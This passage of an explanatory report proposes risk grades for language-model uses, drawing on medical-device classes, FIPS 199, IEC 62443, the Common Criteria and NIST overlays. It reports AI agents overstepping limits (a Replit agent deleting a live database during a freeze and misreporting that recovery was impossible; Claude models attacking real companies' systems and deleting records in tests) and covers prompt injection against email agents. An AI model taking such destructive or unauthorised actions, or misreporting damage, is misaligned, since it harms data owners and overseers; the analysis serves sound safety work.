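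Lawsuits can't show how often chatbots cause such harm, because people already at risk may be more likely to confide in a chatbot, and lawyers choose cases they think they can win. But grading consequences requires less proof than a court does, only a credible path from the output to the harm. A suicidal person acting on an encouraging reply is such a path, whether or not it explains any of these deaths. OpenAI's defence, even if correct, applies to only one case. More than 100 referrals to help would be good evidence of a safeguard, but they wouldn't reduce the worst harm possible if that safeguard failed.

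### The same answer for different readers

Advice that is safe for most people can be dangerous for a few. Advice to skip meals, for example, may be fine for a healthy adult but very harmful to someone recovering from an eating disorder. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much such differences affect safety ratings. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions about health and personal finance, modelled on Reddit posts. Each field had four themes, with six questions per theme.

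The researchers also recruited people with postgraduate degrees and professional experience in healthcare or financial advice, who invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. A highly vulnerable client had several problems at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. Another model, OpenAI's o3, then rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without a client profile and once with one.

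Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 ("safe"), but for highly vulnerable clients the same answers scored about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This two-point drop appeared with all three models and in both fields. For clients of medium vulnerability, the health answers lost about one point and the financial answers hardly changed. For clients of low vulnerability, the answers scored 5 to 6, so the rating without a profile was slightly too low.

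Even when users mention relevant facts about themselves, the model may not adjust its answer enough. In a second experiment, the researchers added one, three or five facts about the client to the question. The score for highly vulnerable clients rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating that ignored who was asking. A poor choice of facts doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because on the health themes, the five facts that users said they would be most likely to share overlapped almost completely with the five that professionals considered most relevant.

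The exact numbers should be treated with caution because nobody checked o3's ratings against those of human experts. Some of the drop may come from o3 giving any answer a lower rating when the client is described as being in serious trouble. The direction is still plausible, so a deployer should grade a chatbot for the most vulnerable people who can realistically be expected to use it, because a good average score can hide the danger to them. For a public symptom-advice service, these people include patients who are alone, confused or very ill.

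### Why an agent's reach determines its grade

An agent's reach is everything that its credentials, tools and network connections allow it to read or change, which is often much more than its task requires. An accident in July 2025 shows why the grade should depend on reach. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to production systems.

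The freeze failed because the agent could still delete the data. If the company had graded the agent by its instructions, the agent would have looked nearly harmless during the freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. That separation limits what the agent can affect, so it could justify a lower grade, unlike a more strongly worded instruction.

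The harm was also more reversible than it first seemed. The agent's output indicated that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin restored it by hand. A deployer that wants to claim reversibility should therefore test its backups in advance rather than rely on the agent's description of the damage.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulated exercise without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Another attacked a real company with the same name as the exercise's fictional target, copying user data in bulk and deleting records.

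Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a person watching would have had plenty of time to intervene. But one incident happened in January 2026, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. Comparing an agent's speed with the speed of human correction is therefore misleading unless someone is watching.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models treated the targets as simulated in their written reasoning. In September it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. The consequence grade doesn't depend on what the models "believed", which researchers may dispute for a long time. Anthropic thinks none of the incidents would have occurred if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as planned. But according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and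 security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet in a UK AI Security Institute test where the testers had deliberately provided access.

Grading every agent by what it could reach would put almost all useful agents in grade 4, because an agent with an internet connection could in principle attack any computer connected to the same network. The grades would then stop distinguishing between uses. The 2026 incidents don't justify grading every agent this way. The models had been instructed to carry out a cyberattack and ran without the safeguards of the released products, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A sensible compromise is to grade an ordinary agent by what it can do with the access it already has, without breaking into anything, and to grade an agent built for security testing by every system its network connection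 can reach.

The compromise may become too lenient if models attack other systems without being told to. In a simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took such actions in about 30%. These tests involved hacking tasks, so they are weak evidence of how an agent that answers email would behave.

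### How often agents take risky actions

Most agent actions seem harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way. Only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were for software engineering.

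A share of 0.8% is still about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. An agent that made 200 typical calls during a task would take 1.6 irreversible actions on average. Most of these would do no harm, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. They also won't be evenly spread, because an agent that answers customers takes one with every reply and one that edits drafts may never take any.

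Claude also scored the riskiness of the calls from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possibly substantial harm). The calls that retrieved patients' medical records averaged 4.4, and those that installed software fixes on live web applications averaged 3.6. Calls that planted hidden code to steal access keys had the highest listed average, 6.0. Anthropic suspects that many of these were security tests.

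The figures on human involvement are probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Claude also judged each call separately, so the study could miss harm that builds up over many steps that each look harmless. The data cover only one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have changed a lot since then.

Humans had some form of involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newcomers let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic sees this as a reasonable move from approving each step to monitoring the work. That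 is reasonable for actions a user can stop partway or undo, but interrupting the agent can't recall an email it has already sent.

A regulator can estimate from this kind of data how many uses fall into each grade. The data can't lower the grade of a particular use, because a coding agent that makes a million harmless edits can still delete the database.

### Small harms multiplied across many users

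A scale that grades each case separately can miss harm that comes from volume. Suppose a chatbot gives fatal advice once in a million conversations. A clinic with 5,000 conversations a year would expect one such reply in 200 years and might reasonably ignore the possibility. A service with ten million conversations a day would expect ten such replies daily.

Volume can also move a use into grade 4. A national symptom-advice service might handle a million conversations a day, with one in 1,000 involving an emergency. If an update makes the chatbot misjudge 5% of these emergencies, it will wrongly reassure 50 people a day. If the staff take a week to notice, it will have wrongly reassured 350 people, more than 100 of whom could suffer severe harm.

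Harms that are small for each person are harder to grade. If a worse search tool wastes two minutes for each of 50 million users, the total is about 190 years, more than two human lifetimes. Hardly anyone would consider this as bad as two deaths, so adding up the losses gives absurd results. But the total still matters. If 1% of a companion app's 20 million users became lonelier because of it, 200,000 people would be worse off, although no single conversation would look like an incident.

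One workable rule is to raise a use by one grade when a single fault could cause minor harm to more than a million people, or moderate harm to more than 10,000, before anyone corrects it. The companion app would then belong in grade 3 even if none of its users were at risk of suicide. The rule treats 10,000 moderate harms as seriously as one severe harm, a moral judgement that a deployer or regulator may want to change.

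The rule would still miss small harms that repeatedly fall on the same people. For example, a CV-screening tool might mark down applicants who took time off to care for a relative. If only one employer uses the tool, such an applicant misses out on one job. If most employers in the occupation use it, the applicant may never work in that occupation again. Each rejection looks moderate, and no employer can see the others' decisions, so only the tool's provider or a regulator could notice that the harm has become severe.

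## How do medical device classes work, and which of their rules fit language models?

Makers of medical software have long graded their products by the worst injury a failure could cause. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) introduced three such classes in 2006 in IEC 62304, its standard for developing and maintaining medical device software. The standard covers software inside equipment such as infusion pumps and software that is itself a medical device. Manufacturers now use the rules as amended by IEC's *Medical device software* (2015).

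### How a manufacturer finds the class

The manufacturer considers the worst case and answers up to three questions.

1. Can the software contribute to a hazardous situation, meaning circumstances that expose someone to a possible source of harm? If not, it belongs in class A.
2. Would the risk still be unacceptable after counting the safety measures outside the software? If not, it also belongs in class A.
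3. How serious is the possible injury? Software that could contribute to death or serious injury belongs in class C, and software that could contribute only to a lesser injury belongs in class B.

Suppose software controls the motor of a hospital bed, and a bug could make the bed crush a patient's hand. The software is in class C. If the manufacturer fits a motor too weak to do more than bruise the hand, the software moves to class B, even though the bug is still there.

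The class determines how much development work the manufacturer must do and document. The table is based on a summary by the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical device manufacturers.

| Class | Worst harm after outside controls | What the manufacturer must document |
|---|---|---|
| A | None, or only an acceptable risk | The requirements, tests of the whole system, and the release |
| B | An injury that isn't serious | All of the above, plus the architecture and the checks on individual parts |
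| C | Death or serious injury | All of the above, plus a detailed design |

Software that nobody has classified counts as class C. That default would suit language models too, because it gives deployers a reason to classify their uses.

### Why the standard assumes that software will fail

Under the 2006 edition, manufacturers had to assume a 100% probability of software malfunction, because experts had no agreed method for estimating how often software fails. Many people thought this applied to every risk calculation. The Johner Institute explains that the 2015 version limits the assumption to choosing the class, so manufacturers can use realistic figures when they later estimate the actual risk.

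Assuming that software fails is different from assuming that someone gets hurt, but Medical Device HQ, a training company, says this distinction is widely misunderstood. In the Johner Institute's example, a program displays the wrong medication. The probability of harm is the probability that the program fails, times the probability that the patient then takes the wrong drug, times the probability that the drug injures them. With invented figures, that might be 1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Only the probability of software failure is fixed at 1, so a nurse who notices the error still reduces the risk by making the patient less likely to take the wrong drug.

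### What can lower a class

A control outside the software can lower the class because it limits the harm even when the software fails. The standard mentions hardware, an independent software system and healthcare procedures. The Johner Institute's examples include a second program, running on its own hardware, that checks the first program's results, and a user who checks the values before anyone acts on them. The manufacturer must verify that each control works. If the control is a person, this usually requires usability tests.

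A monitor inside the same software system can reduce the risk, but it doesn't lower the class. This restriction is sensible because one fault could disable both the software and its monitor.

The Johner Institute also writes that outside measures don't work for standalone software. That seems too strong, because its own list of outside measures includes a check by the user. But a standalone program has no weak motor or mechanical stop, so its manufacturer has fewer options.

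Separate parts of a system can have different classes. A manufacturer that treats several parts as a group must follow the rules for the highest class among them, unless it documents a reason for using a lower one. For class C software, the manufacturer must also identify any separation between parts that safety depends on and state how it will make it effective. The standard's example is to run the parts on different processors that share no resources.

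### The IMDRF matrix

*Software as a Medical Device* (2014), or N12, sorts software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a hardware device. It comes from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a voluntary group of regulators. N12 includes a scale for how much a patient's care depends on the software, which IEC 62304 doesn't rate separately. It offers regulators a common vocabulary but doesn't replace their legal classes.

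One factor is how serious the patient's condition is. A condition is critical if accurate or timely treatment is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. It is serious if accuracy matters for avoiding unnecessary procedures or irreversible damage, but there is normally no emergency. It is non-serious if it develops slowly and predictably and doctors can manage it with minor treatment.

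The other factor is the role of the software's information. Software that treats or diagnoses leads to immediate or near-term action. Software that drives clinical management guides the next step, for example by sorting patients by urgency (triage). Software that informs clinical management provides options or background but doesn't lead to immediate or near-term action.

| Role of the information | Critical condition | Serious condition | Non-serious condition |
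|---|---|---|---|
| Treats or diagnoses | IV | III | II |
| Drives clinical management | III | II | I |
| Informs clinical management | II | I | I |

Category IV has the highest impact. Each step down in either the seriousness of the condition or the influence of the output lowers the category by one, until it reaches I. Software that only informs doctors about a critical condition is therefore in category II, and so is software that treats a non-serious one.

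Software that analyses brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. A phone app that detects interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in category III. Software that stores blood pressure readings for later review is in category I.

Some of IMDRF's placements are debatable. It puts an app that calculates insulin doses for diabetic patients in category II, as an aid to treating a serious condition, even though an insulin overdose can kill. IMDRF also notes in the same document that a serious condition should be treated as critical when lay people use the software without professional support. That would put the app in category III for a patient who relies on it alone.

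Both factors concern consequence. The 2014 framework mentions the transparency of a program's inputs, but only as something that doesn't affect the category.

### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (N81, 2025) supplements the matrix with a list of features that manufacturers should consider describing. The input can come from a human user (including a patient conversing with the software), a medical device, a non-medical device or a consumer product. The output can be a clinical interpretation or intervention, a recommendation about the next step in the workflow, or data such as a measurement.

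Autonomy has four levels. At the lowest level, a user considers the output before deciding what to do. Supervised software acts without approval, but a user can stop it. Conditionally autonomous software acts alone only in certain cases, and fully autonomous software needs no user intervention.

To show why conditional autonomy deserves attention, the document describes a program that searches health records for signs of prediabetes. A doctor reviews every patient the program flags but never hears about those who score below its threshold. The doctor can therefore correct a false alarm but not a missed patient. The CV-screening tool has the same problem if the recruiter reads only the top 20 applications.

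IMDRF comes closest to addressing input openness in an example about Parkinson's disease. Software that measures a patient's tremor may present more hazards to consider if its data come from a consumer wearable rather than a regulated medical device, because the software's manufacturer may not control the wearable's performance. The concern is measurement quality, not attackers. IMDRF puts all human users in one category, so a nurse entering a temperature and a stranger attempting prompt injection would count as the same kind of source.

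IMDRF also advises manufacturers to write specific statements of intended use and avoid "excessively general and/or open-ended language". Its sample statement has blanks for the condition, the patients, the users, the setting, the inputs and the outputs. The provider of a chatbot that accepts any medical complaint from anyone would struggle to fill in these blanks, and patients could ignore whatever statement it wrote.

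IMDRF recommends choosing the risk category before adding any controls, whereas IEC takes outside controls into account first. IMDRF's order keeps a record of the original danger. If a nurse reviews a chatbot's advice, managers can see from the high category why that review is needed. IEC's order rewards manufacturers for adding controls, which is useful if the controls work. A deployer of a language model could record the grades before and after controls, so that anyone considering removing a control later can see what depends on it.

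### Why standards bodies are reducing the number of classes

A draft second edition of IEC 62304 would replace the three classes with two levels of "process rigour", meaning how thorough the development work must be. According to NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025), Level I essentially replaces class A, and Level II replaces classes B and C. Under the project's design specification, as described in IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026), software qualifies for Level I if a preliminary risk analysis finds that it can't contribute to a hazardous situation, and software that implements a risk control belongs in Level II.

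The Johner Institute expects the final draft of the new edition no earlier than 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. It reported in July 2026 that the first committee draft had attracted almost 1,500 comments and that a second would follow within weeks. Critical Software claims that the final-draft stage began in May 2026, but IntuitionLabs still described the revision as a committee draft in October. Even the 2029 date may be optimistic. IEC's *Health software* (2021), an earlier draft of the second edition, already used levels of process rigour, but according to a webinar recap by Jama Software, it stalled because the main stakeholders couldn't agree.

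The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) replaced three "levels of concern" with two documentation levels, Basic and Enhanced. Enhanced applies where a software failure could pose a probable risk of death or serious injury, judged before any risk controls are applied. Basic applies to everything else, and the level reflects the device as a whole, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The levels determine what a manufacturer submits to the FDA, not what it must produce during development.

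The two reforms both leave two classes but divide them at different points. Software that could cause only a minor injury would need the stricter Level II under the draft standard but only Basic documentation for the FDA. The move to two classes is therefore not evidence of a natural boundary between safe and dangerous software. More likely, each body kept the distinction it needed, since the FDA has to decide how much documentation to read and IEC has to decide how much work to require.

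The Johner Institute opposes separating class B from class C. It argues that competent developers produce a detailed design anyway, and that debating the class sometimes takes more time than the lower class would save. But the distinction may survive, as members of the German standards committee are discussing whether manufacturers could partly reintroduce classes B and C in their own plans for Level II software. In its 2025 document, IMDRF also questions whether completely rigid categories are always possible or useful.

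A boundary between classes is worth having only if it changes what someone must do. Four grades of input and four of consequence give 16 combinations, and few organisations could maintain 16 different sets of safeguards. Most combinations should probably share safeguards. The separate grades would still be useful as a record of why a use needs those safeguards.

### The symptom-advice chatbot in both schemes

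Suppose the symptom-advice chatbot counts as a medical device. Under IEC 62304, it can contribute to a hazardous situation, because it might tell a patient having a heart attack to wait until morning. The patient reads the reply before acting but is unlikely to spot the error. Because there is no other control and the patient could die, the chatbot is in class C. It would be in Level II under the draft and would need Enhanced documentation for the FDA.

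A nurse who approves every reply would be an outside control. If usability tests showed that nurses reliably caught dangerous advice, the manufacturer could argue for a lower class. That might work for a clinic, but a national service with a million conversations a day would need more than 2,000 nurses working eight-hour shifts, even if each conversation took only a minute to check.

A simpler control would be a separate program that looks for words such as "chest pain" and shows the emergency number before the model replies. It would miss a patient who writes that it feels like an elephant is sitting on them. The program is worth having, but the chatbot should stay in class C because patients the program misses could still die.

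Under the 2014 IMDRF framework, triage drives clinical management. Software for several conditions takes the highest category that applies, and the chatbot accepts any symptom, including signs of life-threatening illness, so it belongs in category III. It would move to category IV if the provider described its purpose as diagnosis, and to category II if the provider described its purpose as giving only background information. The model might give the same answers in all three cases. IEC 62304 is less sensitive to such wording because its classification starts from what could go wrong.

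The 2025 autonomy scale would put the chatbot at the lowest level, because a patient considers the advice before acting. But that review protects a frightened patient who is alone at night much less than the level implies. IMDRF also asks whether the user in the loop is a healthcare professional, and the answer is more informative than the level.

### Assumed failure when someone chooses the failure

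Assuming that the software will fail makes even more sense for language models than for conventional software. Testers can't put a useful upper limit on the failure rate when an attacker picks the input, so a class based on that rate would be a guess. IMDRF's 2025 document also suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1 when estimating risk. It notes that security specialists often consider how easily someone could exploit a weakness instead of how likely harm is.

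For language models, however, "failure" must also include errors that an attacker may be able to choose, unlike the errors a conventional bug produces, which nobody chose. A deployer should therefore assume that the model produces the most harmful output its tools and readers allow. This matches David C's worst case for prompt injection, in which the attacker has direct access to the tools.

An attacker can also change the later probabilities in the calculation. Suppose a clerk catches 95% of the invoice sorter's ordinary errors before any money leaves the company, so 5% get through. A fraudster who designs invoices to fool both the model and the clerk might get 50% of them through, ten times the rate for ordinary errors. Tests of a human check should therefore include deliberate deception as well as ordinary errors.

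Because classification assumes failure, a model that errs once in a million replies gets the same class as one that errs once in ten. This would be unfair if the class alone decided whether an organisation could use the model, but in IEC 62304 it only determines how carefully the manufacturer must work. A more reliable model can still have a lower estimated risk, which may be the reason to approve it.

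### Which controls are independent of a language model?

The rule that only outside controls lower the class also applies to language models, but "outside" needs a stricter definition. For example, a company's mail server might block an email agent from forwarding anything outside the company. The server checks only the address and doesn't interpret the message, so hidden instructions can't change what it blocks. This control could justify a lower grade for harms that depend on forwarding mail to outsiders.

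A second language model that reads the same mail and approves each action is much less independent, because hidden text that deceives the agent may deceive the checker too. Running the two models on separate processors prevents hardware faults from spreading, but it doesn't stop an attack contained in text that both models read. Nasr and colleagues found that combining several filters did not stop adaptive attackers.

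The same applies to separating parts of a system. A company could have one model read strangers' mail without any tools and another use tools on the employee's behalf. If the first model passes a free-text summary to the second, the summary can include an attacker's instruction. If ordinary software lets the first model pass only one of ten fixed labels, no instruction can get through. The first model can then have a lower grade, as long as none of the labels triggers something harmful.

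The draft standard puts software that implements a risk control in Level II, and this rule is also worth copying. The program that looks for "chest pain" would then need to be built and tested as rigorously as the chatbot it protects. Otherwise a company could justify a dangerous product with a filter that nobody had properly built or tested.

### Harms that medical classes leave out

The 2015 classes cover only harm to the patient, the operator or other people, and the line between B and C depends on how serious an injury is. Under these rules, the CV-screening tool would probably be in class A, and so would an email agent that could leak an employee's private correspondence. NSF reports that the draft second edition extends the definition of harm to include damage to property and the environment, but the definition would still leave out lost opportunities and most losses of privacy.

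IMDRF's 2025 document covers a broader range of harms. Psychological injury can count as harm, which matters for the companion chatbot. So can a "reduction of effectiveness", such as bias that makes a decision system worse even if no patient is directly injured. A hiring tool that unfairly rejects applicants fits that description well.

IEC's classes also have no level above the one that covers a single death, so the chatbot is in class C whether it serves one clinic or a whole country. The 2014 IMDRF framework does consider public health, and it places software that screens for pandemic outbreaks in category IV, but it has no general rule about the number of users. A scale for language models can keep the questions from these schemes, but it needs its own list of harms and a way to count the people affected.

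### Why a careful process says little about a trained model

IEC 62304 grades the work that goes into software because, as IMDRF's 2014 document notes, testing alone can't establish that software is safe. This is reasonable for conventional software because programmers write the rules the program follows, so reviewers can compare the code with the design and look for mistakes.

A language model's behaviour comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training. Class C requires a design detailed enough for someone to implement each unit correctly, but no document could tell a programmer which numbers to write. Test coverage, the share of the code that tests have run, doesn't help either. The Johner Institute suggests that new conventional software should fail in at most 1 in 100 use cases if its makers follow good practice and test nearly all the relevant code. But testing a language model with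 a single "hello" runs practically all its code, and the tester learns almost nothing about how the model will answer a question about chest pain.

A manufacturer could therefore complete every class C document for the chatbot without knowing whether its advice is safe, because IEC 62304 leaves the final validation of a device to other standards. The draft revision applies to health software with AI, but it also excludes data quality and the validation of AI's "emergent characteristics", according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 62304 BS EN 62304 Ed2. Medical device software*. As of July 2026, the draft's guidance on AI was in an annex without mandatory requirements, according to IntuitionLabs.

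Process requirements are still useful for everything around the model. Since 2015, manufacturers in every class have had to record which version they tested, retest after changes and document known faults. A deployer that skips these steps may not know which model its test results apply to.

For classes B and C, the manufacturer must also identify the kinds of defect its programming technology tends to introduce, and document evidence that these defects don't create unacceptable risk. For a language model, the list would have to include invented facts and prompt injection. The evidence would have to come from the model's behaviour or from controls that work when the model fails, because no design document can show that the model will answer a patient's next question safely.

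## How do security levels work, and what do they add?

The classes in IEC 62304 deal mainly with failures that nobody intends, while security grading schemes also account for people who cause failures on purpose. FIPS 199, a US government standard, grades the harm a security breach could do. IEC 62443, a series of standards for industrial control systems, grades the attacker a system must resist. The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating IT products, grades how thoroughly evaluators have examined a product. These schemes measure danger, protection and evidence respectively, and readers can easily confuse the three when they see only a label such as "class 3".

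### FIPS 199 grades the harm

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes FIPS 199, *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). Federal agencies must use it for everything except classified information and national security systems. An agency separately rates the consequences of three kinds of loss: loss of confidentiality (someone reads information without permission), integrity (someone changes or destroys it without permission) and availability (people can't get it when they need it).

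| Impact | Effect on the organisation | Harm to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It performs its main functions noticeably less well | Minor |
| Moderate | It performs its main functions significantly less well | Significant, but not deadly or life-threatening |
| High | It can't perform one or more of its main functions | Death or life-threatening injury |

Most systems hold several types of information, so the agency takes the highest rating for each kind of loss. NIST gives the example of a system that controls the power supply of a large military installation. Losing the integrity or availability of its sensor data would have a high impact, while its office records are rated low for all three kinds of loss. The system is therefore first rated low for confidentiality and high for integrity and availability. The managers then raise the confidentiality rating to moderate because a breach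 could reveal how the system works.

The highest of the three ratings becomes the level of the whole system, so the power plant's system is rated high. That level selects one of three sets of safeguards in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020). NIST uses the highest rating because one kind of loss usually leads to another. If an email agent leaks a password-reset message, for example, the loss of confidentiality lets a stranger log in to another system and change its records.

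An agency then adjusts the baseline to its circumstances, and must justify in writing any safeguard it leaves out. The baselines don't address malicious insiders or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who persist for a long time), so an agency that faces either will probably need more safeguards. NIST lists public access among the circumstances that can justify an adjustment, so an internal database and a website that anyone can write to may start with the same baseline. FIPS 199 tells agencies to consider threats and vulnerabilities alongside the impact category, but provides no scale for them.

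FIPS 199 also fits agents poorly because it rates a system by the information the system holds. For simplicity, NIST assumes that this rating covers the worst that the system's running programs could do. This is reasonable for a filing system, but an email agent could persuade a colleague to pay a fraudulent invoice from an account that appears nowhere in the inbox. A deployer borrowing this method should rate the agent's tools as well as its data.

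### IEC 62443 grades the attacker

Industrial control systems run factories, power grids and waterworks. IEC 62443 has four security levels for them, each describing a more capable attacker.

| Level | What the system must resist |
|---|---|
| 1 | Accidents and casual misuse |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means, few resources, general skills and low motivation |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources, specialist skills and moderate motivation |
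| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources, specialist skills and high motivation |

The ISA Security Compliance Institute's *62443 SL2 as a Minimum Baseline* (2024) recommends at least level 2, because level 1 covers only coincidental or casual access and misuse. The institute runs a certification programme, so it benefits when companies want higher levels. But its reasoning is sound and applies equally to language models, because a model that reads mail from strangers will face deliberate attacks from some of them.

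IEC 62443 distinguishes three security levels: the target level an installation needs, the capability level a product can provide when configured properly, and the achieved level the installation actually reaches. A factory might need level 3 and buy a product capable of it, but fall short because someone left the default password in place. A vendor's published rate of resistance to prompt injection similarly describes capability, not the security a deployer has achieved after connecting the model to a mailbox.

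The standard also has engineers divide an installation into zones, each containing equipment with similar security needs, and control the connections between zones. An office printer and a chemical reactor can then have different target levels, as long as someone who takes over the printer can't use it to reach the reactor.

The attacker scale is harder to apply to prompt injection because it assumes that skill, resources and motivation rise together. Anyone can copy a skilled attacker's text into an email, so someone with few resources and no specialist knowledge may carry out a level 3 attack. A deployer should therefore base the target level on which attacks are in circulation and what a successful one would be worth, rather than on a guess about how skilled its attackers are.

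### The Common Criteria grade the examination

Under the Common Criteria, a vendor writes a security target, which lists what the product protects, which threats it resists and what the vendor assumes about the product's surroundings. An independent laboratory then examines the product against that document at one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs).

| Level | Official description | What the examination involves |
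|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | Checks that the product behaves as its documents describe |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | Adds the basic design and the developer's own test results |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Adds fuller testing and checks on how the developer works |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Adds the detailed design and some of the source code |
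| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Adds a design in a structured, more precise notation |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Adds stricter checks that the design and the product agree |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | Adds mathematical proof about the design |

A high level means that a security claim has been checked thoroughly, not that the protection is strong. For example, a manufacturer might claim only that its door lock will stop a toddler. An inspector could study the drawings, measure every spring and test a thousand locks until they were almost certain the claim was true, but a burglar could still open the lock with a screwdriver.

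Windows 2000 similarly received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. Its evaluators used US government requirements for organisations with well-managed, non-hostile users, which assumed that the only threats were inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. Ten months later, the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The certificate was still accurate because it did not cover resistance to a deliberate attack of that kind.

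The levels are partly related to strength, since at higher levels the evaluators must also look for weaknesses that a more capable attacker could exploit. But they work within the assumptions of the security target. If the vendor assumes that all users are friendly, the evaluators won't treat a hostile user's attack as a failure.

The highest levels mostly suit small products with narrow claims. Some data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction, have reached EAL7. A large language model could not reach that level, because nobody can write a formal design that explains what billions of trained parameters will do. The software that decides which of a model's requests to carry out is a much better candidate for the highest levels.

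### Why the US scheme abandoned the levels

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme, began to move away from evaluation levels around 2009. Vendors could write their own security targets, so two firewalls with EAL4 certificates might have been evaluated against quite different security claims. Laboratories also interpreted the general instructions differently. Evaluations at the middle levels took so long and required so much paperwork that a vendor had often released a newer version before the certificate arrived.

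NIAP now requires a product to conform exactly to a protection profile, a set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls or mobile phones. The profile also specifies the tests, so buyers can compare certificates. In 2014, the countries that accept each other's certificates made a similar change. They agreed to recognise evaluations against jointly written profiles and, where none applied, evaluations only up to EAL2.

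Profiles give a vendor no credit for exceeding the requirements, and a new type of product can't receive a certificate until someone writes a profile for it. Still, the change is a useful precedent for language models. Unlike "evaluated to level 4," a requirement such as "an email agent that reads outside mail must not forward anything to a new address without approval" is something a laboratory can test and a buyer can understand.

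### NIST's control overlays for AI

NIST is writing something similar for AI, using overlays to adapt its existing safeguards to particular kinds of system. An overlay is a set of changes to a baseline for one technology or setting. NIST published a concept paper for the project, then called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the project became COSIS on 20 October 2026, because an executive order had told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Organisations don't have to use the overlays.

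NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the project's five use cases by what the system does. The right-hand column shows where the six example uses would probably fit.

| NIST's use case | Example uses |
|---|---|
| Generative AI used as an assistant | Symptom-advice chatbot, companion chatbot |
| Predictive AI, which includes classification and CV review | Invoice sorter, CV-screening tool |
| A single agent | Email agent, coding agent |
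| Several agents working together | None |
| Security controls for AI developers | None |

The invoice sorter could fall under either of two overlays, because it classifies documents but runs on a generative model. NIST (2026) allows organisations to combine overlays, so the company could use both.

NIST does not appear to have released a public draft of any overlay by late October 2026. It first hoped to release one early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI and set a new target of April to June. On 20 October the project page still listed only the concept paper and the outline, and NIST's *News & Updates* shows no overlay from 25 June to 22 October. The agent overlay is last in the planned order, and NIST intends to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

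The outline assumes that AI systems have a moderate impact and that their owners have already put the moderate baseline in place. A common starting point saves NIST from writing each overlay three times. But moderate impact excludes deaths, so the assumption is wrong for the coding agent if hospitals run its software. NIST has asked for comments on the assumption and plans to revisit it.

### Does sorting by use case capture input openness?

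NIST's outline considers who supplies the input in its two scenarios for predictive AI. In one, a company predicts equipment failures from its own sensor data. In the other, an employer screens CVs, which NIST describes as "public-facing input data". But both scenarios share one overlay and one assumed impact. The difference in input would mostly affect the explanatory notes for each safeguard.

One safeguard under consideration, "Restrict Inputs to Trusted Sources and Approved Formats", would work well for the sensors. It is least practical for the CVs, where it is most needed, because the employer can't restrict them to trusted sources. The employer could still replace free-text CVs with a form, but would lose much of the information that makes a CV useful.

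NIST's outline also suggests checking incoming data for system commands, much as engineers detect SQL injection, the database attack that David C contrasts with prompt injection. That may work for a conventional predictive model that reads numbers, but it is riskier for language models. If the CV-screening tool uses a language model, a sentence praising the applicant can act as an attack without resembling a command.

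The agent use case shows most clearly that NIST's categories don't measure openness. According to ExecutiveGov, the concept paper describes an office assistant that can create calendar entries as an example of an agent. If this assistant reads only its owner's requests, its input is in-house. The email agent and the invoice sorter both read strangers' mail, but only the email agent belongs to the same use case as the office assistant.

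Use cases still help in choosing safeguards. Any agent, for example, needs limits on its tools, which don't apply to a chatbot without tools. A deployer could therefore record the use case alongside the grades for input and consequence, without using it to replace either.

### AI Assurance Levels grade an audit

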